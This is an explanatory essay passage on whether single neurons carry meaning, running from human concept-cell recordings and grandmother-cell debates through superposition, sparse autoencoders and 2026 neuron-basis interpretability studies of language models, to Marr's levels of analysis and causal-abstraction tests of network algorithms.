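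The team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were mixed signals from neighboring cells. In all, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. The researchers then showed several new photographs of each person or thing that had drawn a response. For 51 units, the response held across very different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell fired to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another fired to photographs of Halle Berry and to her written name. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that researchers could tell from the firing who was in the picture, but generally not which picture of that person it was.

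These cells look much like Konorski's gnostic units, but what each one stood for was less certain than the nicknames imply. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell did not fire when Aniston appeared beside her former husband, Brad Pitt, but did fire to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Another cell responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple, which the patient could not tell apart. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* found that when a cell in this region responds to several things, the person usually associates them with each other. The Aniston cell may therefore have stood for something more like *Friends*, or a memory of watching it.

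The supplement to the 2005 paper reports that the wire recording the Aniston cell also picked up a cell that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant. If the team had not separated the two signals, they would have reported a single unit that responded to both people.

### How many things one cell responds to

A hundred pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognize, so a cell that responds to one of them may also respond to dozens of things the experimenters didn't show. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated how many things such a cell responds to.

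The figures above are enough for a rough calculation. About 13.3% of the units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average, so the average unit responded to 0.133 × 0.028, or roughly 0.37%, of the pictures. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things and the pictures were a fair sample of them, the average unit would respond to 37 to 112 things. Waydo and colleagues used a fuller statistical model and estimated about half a percent, or 50 to 150 things.

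If every cell responded to exactly one of 10,000 things, a hundred pictures should activate about one cell in a hundred, or about ten of the 993 units. The team found that 132 responded. However, the researchers chose pictures of things their patients knew well, so the pictures were not a fair sample.

Collins and Jin raise a more serious objection: an average is not very informative if the cells are of different kinds. If every unit responded to 0.37% of things, about 28% of units should have responded to something in a set of 90 pictures, usually to only one of them. About half as many units responded, and they responded to two or three pictures on average, so some must have been much less selective than others. Collins and Jin fitted the data with two populations. Fewer than 5% of the detected cells belonged to a broadly responding population, and the rest were so selective that they could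 stand for 100,000 categories or more. Collins and Jin also point out that experimenters are most likely to miss the most selective cells, since these stay silent unless the right picture appears. There may be 30 silent cells for every one that researchers report.

This shows that the estimate of 50 to 150 things cannot rule out grandmother cells, but it doesn't show that they exist. A test with a hundred pictures would rarely distinguish a cell that responds to one thing in 100,000 from a cell that responds to five.

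### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the theory in 2009, arguing that single cells stand for familiar things, such as well-known people, objects and words. David Plaut and James McClelland answered in 2010 that the brain has too few neurons to have one for everything a person experiences, and gave the example of a particular tulip on McClelland's dining room table. Bowers replied that the tulip needs its own cell only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips, and that otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough.

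In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao published what many took to be the end of the matter. They described each face as a point in a space of 50 dimensions, which capture differences in shape and appearance. Each face cell in their monkeys had a preferred direction in that space, and its firing rate depended on how far along that direction the face lay. Such a cell fires at the same rate for countless different faces. If its direction runs from close-set to wide-set eyes, for example, it will not distinguish two people whose eyes are equally far apart. The activity of about 200 cells together was enough to identify the face. (With no noise, 50 suitable cells would do, just as 50 independent equations determine 50 unknowns.)

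Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objects that the monkeys were looking at unfamiliar faces from another species. No version of the theory predicts a cell for a face the animal has never seen, so he is right that the experiment did not test his hypothesis. An earlier experiment by Booth and Rolls (1998) came closer. They put ten plastic objects in monkeys' cages for a while before recording, and found a small group of temporal cells that responded to one or more of these objects from every angle tested.

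However, Bowers makes his theory plausible by allowing a grandmother cell to respond to similar things too, as long as it responds less strongly. On his account, recognition happens only when the cell's firing passes a threshold. This version is hard to distinguish from a sparse code unless someone can find the threshold and show that the rest of the brain uses it.

### Whether selective cells do any work

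Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, concede that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they matter. They compare such a cell to a small light on a food-serving machine. The light turns red whenever the machine is about to serve pie, so it is perfectly selective, but unplugging it would not change what the machine serves.

Their main evidence comes from monkeys that sorted pictures into trees and other things. A program given the activity of 219 inferotemporal neurons correctly identified the picture's category 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not significantly change its accuracy, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories, and more strongly to one, made it much less accurate.

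The result is weaker than it sounds. In their 2002 analysis, Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels removed the neurons only from the recorded data, so they learned which cells were useful to their program but not which ones the monkey used. Also, none of the selective neurons responded to every picture in its preferred category, so none was a grandmother cell for trees. Thomas and French's other argument is that no patient has ever lost the ability to recognize just one familiar person. But the cells for Aniston and Bryant lay next to the same wire. If cells for different people are mixed together like this, a stroke could not destroy only the cells for one person, as Lettvin's surgeon did by taking out 18,000 cells one by one.

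There is also a positive reason for a brain to use cells that are not selective for any one thing. Suppose a monkey must reach left for red under one rule and for green under another, and otherwise reach right. Let *color* be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let *rule* be 1 for the first rule and 0 for the second. A cell that controls the reach must respond when both are 1 and when both are 0, but not when only one of them is. No weighted sum of the two can do this. Adding a cell that fires only for red under the first rule solves the problem:

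*left* = 1 − *color* − *rule* + 2 × *mixed*

This gives 1 in both cases that call for a reach to the left and 0 in the others. The added cell has mixed selectivity, because it responds to a combination of separate parts of the task. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found many such cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in 2013. Hu and colleagues stress that the population still carried information about each part of the task without the neurons that were individually selective for that part. A researcher who kept only the cells selective for a single part would have missed much of the code.

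### Recent recordings, and what the dispute left behind

Newer recordings from humans do not all support the same account. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* identified 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the written name of what it showed. Researchers now call these concept cells. They responded before participants saw the photo story they had to remember, so the task did not create these responses. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that such neurons respond the same way in different contexts.

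Other studies of the same region found broader codes. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* examined 721 neurons in 24 people and concluded that the population as a whole represents categories of picture. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* recorded 1,770 neurons in 15 patients and found some that tracked the kind of object in a picture and others that tracked how memorable the picture was. The studies disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. A team that shows pictures of celebrities and looks for cells that respond mainly to one of them will find such cells, while many cells will turn out to contribute if the team instead trains a program to sort pictures into five categories from the neurons' activity.

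In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) propose that concept cells in the medial temporal lobe are building blocks for memories of events, while the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, stores general knowledge in a more distributed form. This fits H.M.'s inability to form new memories and the two populations of Collins and Jin.

Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the grandmother cell never succeeded as a theory but was a productive failure, because arguing about it made the alternatives explicit, above all sparse coding. Roy (2020), in a commentary on Barwich's article, denies that it failed. Barlow also changed his mind. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes his later remark that grandmother cells "can now be recorded from and studied reliably". Barwich has the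 stronger case on the strict theory, since nobody has shown that a human cell responds to only one thing. But the search for such cells led to the discovery of concept cells.

### Selective units in artificial networks

Researchers who opened up image-recognition networks in the 2010s also began with single units, and found some that responded to dogs, faces or wheels. Ari Morcos and colleagues asked in 2018 whether the selective units were the important ones. They compared a unit's average activation for its favorite class of image, μ₁, with its average for all the others, μ₂:

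*selectivity* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0. The researchers then removed units and measured how much accuracy fell. Selectivity poorly predicted which removals reduced accuracy.

This resembles the finding about trees and has a similar weakness, because a unit that matters only for dogs can hardly change a network's average accuracy over a thousand classes. Hu and colleagues also cite work by David Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units for recognizable objects and showed that manipulating them did change the network's behavior.

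The more troublesome finding was that many units seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The most famous example was a unit in InceptionV1, an image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the simplest case, where a two-unit network represents five features as the corners of a pentagon.

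Each direction is then 72 degrees from the next. Later units can check for each feature by measuring how far the activity lies along its direction. When only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbors, and −0.81 for each of the other two. If the units ignore readings below 0.5, they correctly detect only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their readings both fall to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features are seldom active at the same time. Like a sparse code, it increases capacity but causes some confusion between features.

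If networks work like this, a single unit is the wrong thing to study. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that they train to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few directions *d* from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *f* measures how strongly a direction is present. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the total of the *f* values, so most of them are zero for any given input. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated how well they could interpret the parts of a small language model, on a scale up to 14. The median unit scored 0, and the median direction sampled from the dictionary scored 12.

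The dictionaries turned out to be less reliable than this suggested. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a layer's activity has no unique decomposition of this kind, and that autoencoders trained separately on the same network find different individual directions, although the broader regions of the space that those directions cover are reproducible. Common summary scores often cannot show whether a dictionary reflects anything the network has learned, a problem researchers discovered when they applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights.

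### The return to single units

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with units as with the directions from sparse autoencoders.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went much further and argued that the classic evidence for superposition, some of it Cammarata's own, was a mistake. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog units so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 had also looked hopelessly mixed, but ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100% of its units easy to interpret.

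Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. Its units can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts the two separately. Roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model.

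Whether a unit is polysemantic depends largely on what counts as one job. During training, Cammarata watched one unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls it a single job that branched out, and admits that the percentages depend on the definition and on how many weak activations the judge includes. The same problem arises in deciding whether a cell that fires to Aniston and Kudrow represents one thing or two.

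*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, partly avoids this problem by looking at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the unit promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

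Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether a model's predictions depend mainly on a few strong activations. The model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a handful of its many sub-networks, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of units could also be used to tell passages in which a unit was active from random text, with 95% accuracy. They do not think that every unit has a single meaning, and they found some that are truly polysemantic.

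*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, repeated the test of sparseness on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted how many units each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more units.

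Barlow's doctrine held that single cells are meaningful and that only a few of them need be active at once. The 2026 work is good evidence for something like the first claim in language models, but the second looks doubtful. If predicting one token well takes 286,000 units, labeling every unit would still fall far short of explaining the prediction.

The two sides may also be describing different parts of the system. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. The stream has to carry far more features than it has dimensions, but superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The network would then be a little like the brain as Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose it, with selective cells in one place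 and a distributed code in another.

### What would decide it

The decisive experiment in the brain is still the one Lettvin made up, and no one can do it in a human patient. It would silence the cells that respond to one familiar person, leave neighboring cells alone, and test whether the patient stops recognizing that person but still recognizes others. If the patient still recognizes that person, the cells may be like the light on the food machine, or other cells may have taken over, as they did after many of the injuries that Goltz and his successors studied.

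Researchers can do this in a network, where they can also replace the hundred pictures with billions of words. Shone and Dunlap have taken a step in this direction. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, but that those units generally stand for concepts related to the fact. This counts against one unit per fact, but it is consistent with many partly redundant units that people can interpret.

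To choose between units and directions, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as one job. Judges who do not know which is which could then label randomly chosen units, directions from sparse autoencoders, and random directions as a control, using weak activations as well as strong ones. The labels should predict how changing a unit or direction affects the model's behavior on new text, and each side should have the same number of parts. Early practical tests have had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap report in *Part 2* of their study that single units steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labeling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

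## Starting from theory: Marr's levels and the case for behavior first

Lesion studies and single-cell recordings start from the parts of the brain and work toward what the parts achieve. David Marr wanted to start instead with the problem the brain has to solve. He came to this view after several years of building theories from circuits.

### From the cerebellum to the theory of the task

In 1969 Marr published a theory of the cerebellum, which Flourens had cut away in layers from a pigeon. He proposed that its circuit is a memory that learns to associate one pattern of activity with another. As Sejnowski explains in *David Marr* (1991), this memory needs an outside "teacher" to instruct its synapses, the junctions between neurons, much as engineers now train artificial neural networks on labeled examples. Marr then published even more detailed theories of the neocortex and the hippocampus.

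By 1976 Marr had moved to MIT and was less satisfied with his cerebellar theory. He wrote that it described a mechanism and predicted what physiologists should find, but did not show how the brain could use that mechanism to carry out a skilled movement. In 1974 he had tried starting instead from a problem, how to judge the lightness of a surface, and matching its solution to the cells of the retina. Later recordings did not bear out that theory's predictions, and Sejnowski thinks the visual cortex probably judges lightness.

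Marr was also reacting to other people's theories. According to *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, he thought that neuroscientists studying vision focused too much on circuits, and AI researchers too much on data structures and algorithms. He found only two theories that explained why a mental ability takes the form it does: Noam Chomsky's theory of language and James Gibson's theory of visual perception.

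Marr worked out his alternative with the physicist Tomaso Poggio, who had been studying the visual system of the fly. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had distinguished between circuits, algorithms and the behavior of the whole animal. In the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing "behavior" with "computation". Unlike a description of behavior, a description of the computation also covers why the animal does what it does.

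In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) called their four levels "nearly independent". Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians can define it without mentioning any machine. A digital computer usually calculates it with a fast step-by-step procedure, while an optical device with a laser and photographic plates calculates it in parallel. The hardware largely determines which procedure is best, but both machines perform the same computation.

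Marr concluded that the top level was both the most important and the most neglected. He argued that it was the most important because what the brain computes depends more on the problem it has to solve than on its hardware. In *Vision* (1982), he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that a computational theory has to look outside the brain. For example, Marr proposed that early vision finds edges by calculating where the brightness of an image changes most sharply. This works because sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the boundaries of objects. In a world where they didn't, the same calculation would be useless for finding objects.

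This was also Marr's main point in his reply to Barlow's doctrine about single cells. The reply comes from an imaginary conversation at the end of *Vision*, which Information Philosopher's *David Marr* quotes. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, so perception must ultimately depend on them. But he objected that Barlow's description leaves out the theory of the task.

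### Matching the images from two eyes

Marr's best example of such a theory concerned stereo vision, the perception of depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and the size of this shift is called disparity. To measure it, the brain must choose a spot on a surface in one image, find the same spot in the other, and compare the two positions.

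Finding the same spot in both eyes' images is the hard part. Bela Julesz had shown that people can do this without first recognizing any object. He used random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like meaningless dots to either eye alone. When each eye views one of them, a shape stands out in depth, even though each dot has many possible matches in the other image.

Suppose a row of the left image has dots at positions 2, 5 and 9, and the same row of the right image has dots at 3, 6 and 10. There are nine possible matches, with these disparities:

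| | Right dot at 3 | Right dot at 6 | Right dot at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left dot at 2** | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| **Left dot at 5** | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Left dot at 9** | −6 | −3 | 1 |

The images alone don't determine which matches are right, so Marr and Poggio solved the problem with two facts about the physical world. First, a mark on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot can have at most one disparity, which they called uniqueness. Second, matter holds together, so most of an image shows smooth surfaces and only a small part shows boundaries. Disparity should therefore change smoothly almost everywhere, which they called continuity.

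Uniqueness allows one match in each row and column of the table, which leaves six ways to pair all the dots. Continuity favors the diagonal, where all three matches have a disparity of 1.

They then designed a network to enforce both constraints. It has one cell for each possible match, and a cell is either on (1) or off (0). Cells excite nearby cells that stand for the same disparity, and inhibit cells that would use one of the same dots. In each round, every cell adds up its inputs:

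*total* = *support* − ε × *rivals* + *start*

Here *support* is the number of active neighbors with the same disparity, *rivals* is the number of active cells that compete for one of its dots, and *start* is 1 if the images allow the match. The number ε sets the strength of the inhibition. The cell is on in the next round if its total reaches a threshold.

Let ε be 0.25 and the threshold be 1, and let all nine cells start on. Each correct cell has two supporters and four rivals, so its total is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and it stays on. Each false cell has four rivals and no supporters, so its total is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, and it turns off. In the second round, the correct cells have no active rivals, so their totals rise to 3. Each false cell has two active rivals and a total of 0.5, so it stays off, and only the correct cells on the diagonal remain on.

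Real stereograms have far more dots and take more rounds. In Marr's demonstration, a square emerged from the background over 14 rounds. The method worked both when dots filled half the image and when they filled less than 5% of it.

Marr stressed that he derived the pattern of excitation and inhibition from the problem, not from anything he knew about neurons. Yet it led to the prediction that the brain contains layers of cells, one for each disparity, with excitation within a layer and inhibition between layers. He believed this was the first time anyone had followed a problem from the theory of the task to predictions for psychology and physiology. But he left open whether the brain uses this algorithm or a simpler one that scans the images.

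### How the theory and the program fared

The network always settled on an answer, although at first nobody could prove that it would. In 1982, John Hopfield showed that when cells influence one another equally in both directions, as they do in this network, one can define a quantity called energy that falls until the network comes to rest. Marr and Poggio had in effect arranged for the low points of this energy to be solutions to the matching problem.

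The network did less well as an account of the brain. Sejnowski reports that Marr came to doubt it, because people see depth in most images too quickly for the many rounds of signals it needed. In 1979 Marr and Poggio published a theory with a faster algorithm that used filters of several sizes and could handle real images, but it too left parts of human stereo vision unexplained. They kept the two constraints and changed the algorithm. This is a good argument for distinguishing the levels, because the evidence about speed counted against the first network but not against the theory of the task.

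Stereo vision was only one part of Marr's program. He thought the visual system first turns an image into a sketch of its edges and blobs, then into a description of the visible surfaces, and finally into a three-dimensional model built around axes, like a stick figure. This last step offered an explanation for why some patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognize a water pail from the side but not from above. The psychologists who described these patients had called the difficult views "unconventional" without defining the term. On Marr's theory, the difficult views should be the ones that foreshorten an object's main axis, because recognition depends on finding that axis.

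Marr's program did not lead to machines that see well. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) calls several of the program's central ideas dead ends of computer vision. Networks trained on large collections of images overtook it, and their designers did not need a theory of what makes a dog look like a dog.

Poggio partly anticipated this in 2012, when he argued that Marr's scheme lacked a level for learning, because someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognize objects can build one without knowing what algorithm it will end up using. But in the same paper he called deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction", citing Marr's complaint that theories of neural networks do not specify what the network is supposed to compute. A few months later, a deep network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

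The success of learned networks showed that Marr was wrong about the best way to build a vision system. It is much weaker evidence against his view of explanation, because after building the networks, their designers still had to ask what the networks had learned and how they worked.

### The case for studying behavior first

By the 2010s, neuroscientists could manipulate circuits in many more ways than Marr's contemporaries could. Optogenetics, for example, lets them make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off in a moving animal. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) feared that these tools were displacing the study of what animals do. They argued that researchers should usually break a behavior down into its component processes, through careful experiments and theory, before looking for the circuits behind it.

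Their main reason is that different circuits can produce the same behavior (multiple realizability) and one circuit can contribute to several behaviors. Brain tissue can also produce patterns of activity that no natural behavior uses, especially when an experimenter gives the animal an artificial task. A large recording therefore contains many patterns, and researchers can't tell from the recording alone which of them matter.

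They also argue that changing a behavior is not the same as understanding it. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they have lost cells that produce dopamine, and medication that raises dopamine partly restores their speed. But these facts do not explain why a lack of dopamine slows movement. Behavioral experiments suggested that the disease alters how patients unconsciously weigh effort against accuracy, which reduces their motivation to move fast. Experimenters then designed a similar task for mice and found cells whose activity rose and fell with the vigor of the movement. Suppressing those cells made the movements less vigorous. This was an ordinary causal intervention, but the researchers could interpret it because of the earlier work on behavior.

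Krakauer and colleagues think the language of neuroscience often hides the gap. An experimenter silences circuit X, finds that behavior Y stops, and writes that X "underlies" Y. Other papers use "mediates", "regulates", "generates" or "is involved in". These verbs sound like explanations but only restate the experiment's result. An interpretability researcher does the same after removing an attention head, seeing a capability disappear, and concluding that the head "supports" it.

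They use mirror neurons as a cautionary example. In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues described cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. The cells fired both when the monkey performed an action and when it watched someone else perform it. Many researchers reasoned that these cells represent the intention behind the monkey's own action, so when they fire during watching, the monkey must understand the other individual's intention.

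Nobody had shown independently that the monkey understood the intention behind an action. The experiments used actions to make the neurons fire, but included no behavioral test that a monkey could pass only by understanding the intention. The neurons might, for instance, fire because seeing a familiar action prepares the monkey to do something similar. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the field mistook an interpretation for a result. They add that studies of patients do not support the idea that this mechanism is responsible for understanding actions. They also object to saying that a neuron understands, because only a whole animal can understand.

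Another of their examples concerns Marr's work on the cerebellum. People gradually correct their movements when an experimenter disturbs them, for instance by making a cursor move at an angle to the hand. Closer study of this behavior showed that several processes contribute, including learning from errors, learning from reward and deliberate strategies, in proportions that depend on the instructions and feedback. The correction can look like learning from errors alone, and Marr's early work helped inspire a long search for that process in the cerebellum. Even a perfect account of the cerebellar circuit would therefore explain only part of how people adapt.

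Krakauer and colleagues are right that a circuit study needs a good description of behavior. The rats without motor cortex illustrate this well, because their impairment appeared only when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. As further support, they cite a study in which neuroscience's methods failed to explain a microprocessor. Their argument that behavior should be studied first is less convincing. H.M.'s surgery came before Milner's behavioral tests and led her to discover that memory for events can be impaired without impairing memory for skills. Krakauer and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since they recommend starting with behavior "in most cases" and expect findings about circuits to improve theories of behavior.

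### Whether the levels constrain one another

Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel debated Marr's levels at a symposium in 2019 and later published their arguments. Pillow, who had taught the levels enthusiastically for years, argued against them. One of his objections is that Marr's preference for the computational level was poor advice for hard problems. He grants that starting from theory worked for locating sounds, but considers that an easy case. Physiologists made basic discoveries that no theory of the task had anticipated, including grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, and hippocampal replay, in which cells repeat earlier sequences of activity.

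Pillow also doubts that the levels are separate in a brain. A programmer can choose a sorting algorithm without thinking about the chip, but in a neural network the connections may themselves be the computation. He also finds the scheme arbitrary. Researchers often model the brain by training recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, and one can argue for placing such a model at any of the three levels.

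In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel (2024) still finds the levels valuable. The University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* describes Lengyel's position as a pluralist one that builds on Marr's insight and extends it to current computational neuroscience. Lengyel and Pillow are closer than their titles suggest, because Pillow would keep the levels but stop treating them as the default.

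Researchers may also use the levels to protect a theory from evidence. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* calls this use of Marr a "rhetorical escape hatch" for defenders of the hypothesis that the brain combines information according to the laws of probability. They can say that they are only describing the problem the brain solves, and so avoid saying what evidence about cells or processing steps would prove them wrong.

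Mechanist philosophers such as Carl Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini reject a strict separation between levels for a different reason. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), they see the levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism and think a good explanation shows how the levels fit together. If so, a discovery at one level should be able to rule out theories at another.

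Marr's own work supports this. The time people take to see depth ruled out an algorithm. Higher levels can also constrain lower ones. Poggio and Reichardt concluded from the fly's behavior that it computes movement and position in different ways, which suggested separate neural structures. Marr reported early evidence that the two computations relied on different receptor systems, and that some mutant flies had trouble with position but not with movement. Sejnowski also points out that biology appears on almost every page of *Vision*, so Marr did not study the levels independently, though many readers think he advocated doing so.

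Bechtel and Shagrir accept that the levels describe one mechanism but argue that each contributes something the others do not. For example, two components that inhibit each other can, under a wide range of conditions, form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen much lower. Biologists have found this common arrangement in networks of genes, but the explanation of why it acts as a switch does not depend on what the components are, so a list of genes or neurons would leave it out.

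Marr's levels raise different questions, but researchers can't answer them in isolation. This reading seems the best way to keep his distinction. Bechtel and Shagrir also think Marr was too optimistic about the top level, because the facts about the environment that reveal what a system computes are often not obvious.

### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

Marr never said exactly what it takes for a physical system to run a particular algorithm. An early proposal was that the system's physical states must map onto the steps of the algorithm so that the two always change together. Philosophers objected that if any mapping is allowed, almost anything can count as running almost any program. Causal abstraction is stricter because it also requires the system and the algorithm to respond in matching ways when someone intervenes in them.

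*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test and explained it with addition. Suppose a network takes three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. The researchers hypothesize that it first computes an intermediate variable, *S* = *x* + *y*, and then adds *z*. They guess which part of the network holds *S*, run the network on two inputs, and swap that part's activity between the runs. They call this swap an interchange intervention.

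On the input (1, 2, 3) the network gives 6. The researchers then run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activity of the chosen part. Finally they run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that part with the saved activity. If the part really holds *x* + *y*, the network should now combine the 9 from the second input with the 3 from the first:

4 + 5 + 3 = 12

One successful swap doesn't show that the part holds *x* + *y*. If it held *y* + *z* instead, the swap would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the swap should still give 12 if the part holds *x* + *y*, but 15 if it holds *y* + *z*. A complete test would try every pair of inputs, and with three digits there are a million pairs. In practice, researchers try a sample and report the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

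The test is more demanding than probing, in which researchers train a classifier to read a variable from a network's activity. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A swap at that place would change nothing, so the hypothesis would fail. (The selective light on the food-serving machine would fail in the same way.)

They applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A version of BERT, an early language model, reached 88% accuracy on a hard test, while an older type of network reached 46%. Using swaps, they found that BERT's internal states partly followed a tree of logical steps, in which the network first compares matching phrases and then combines the results. They found no such structure in the older network,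 and this internal difference helped to explain the gap in accuracy.

A variable can be spread over many units and share them with other variables, so *Causal Abstraction (2023)* includes swaps of such variables. Researchers usually learn a rotation of the activation space, which lets them swap the activity along a few directions and leave the rest unchanged. *Arithmetic in the Wild (2026)* used this approach on a Llama model and concluded that the model handles cyclic concepts, like the months of the year, with ordinary base-10 addition.

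### When the mapping does the work

The old objection about mappings applies again as soon as researchers allow more than a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small example. A machine receives two pairs of binary digits and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the digits match in both pairs or in neither. One design checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. Another checks the left pair and then computes the answer directly from all four digits, so it has no separate part for the right pair.

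But an observer can define a new variable for the second machine that records whether its result for the left pair agrees with its final answer. This variable always equals the missing check of the right pair. For example, if the left pair matches but the final answer is "not alike", the result and the answer disagree, and the right pair cannot match. So with a suitable choice of variables, the second machine counts as running the first machine's algorithm.

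In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, much more generally, that researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task if they may use any reversible mapping, however complicated. The proof needs a few assumptions that are roughly true of many networks. The most important are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for any desired output, each layer has some activity that would produce it.

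These two assumptions help explain the result. If a layer preserves the whole input, a powerful mapping can recover the input and run the algorithm itself. If every possible output has some activity that produces it, the mapping can then insert whatever activity makes the network give the predicted answer. The swaps therefore succeed even if the network doesn't run the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the task in which GPT-2 small completed a sentence with "Mary". They tested whether each model in Pythia, a family of small language models, had an internal variable for the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear mapping, the swaps gave the predicted output 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. The mapping also worked on small trained models that could not do the task.

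With a simple linear mapping, the score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. That is reassuring, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a principled reason to prefer linear mappings. Choosing one means assuming that the network represents its variables as directions, and there is good evidence that some networks represent some things in other ways. Researchers may therefore miss a real variable if they allow only simple mappings, but complicated mappings may lead them to find one that isn't there.

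The best remedy so far is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. It had apparently memorized facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model used for all of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow. Testing on new inputs answers the claim that causal abstraction is always trivial, but it gives no rule for how different those inputs must be.

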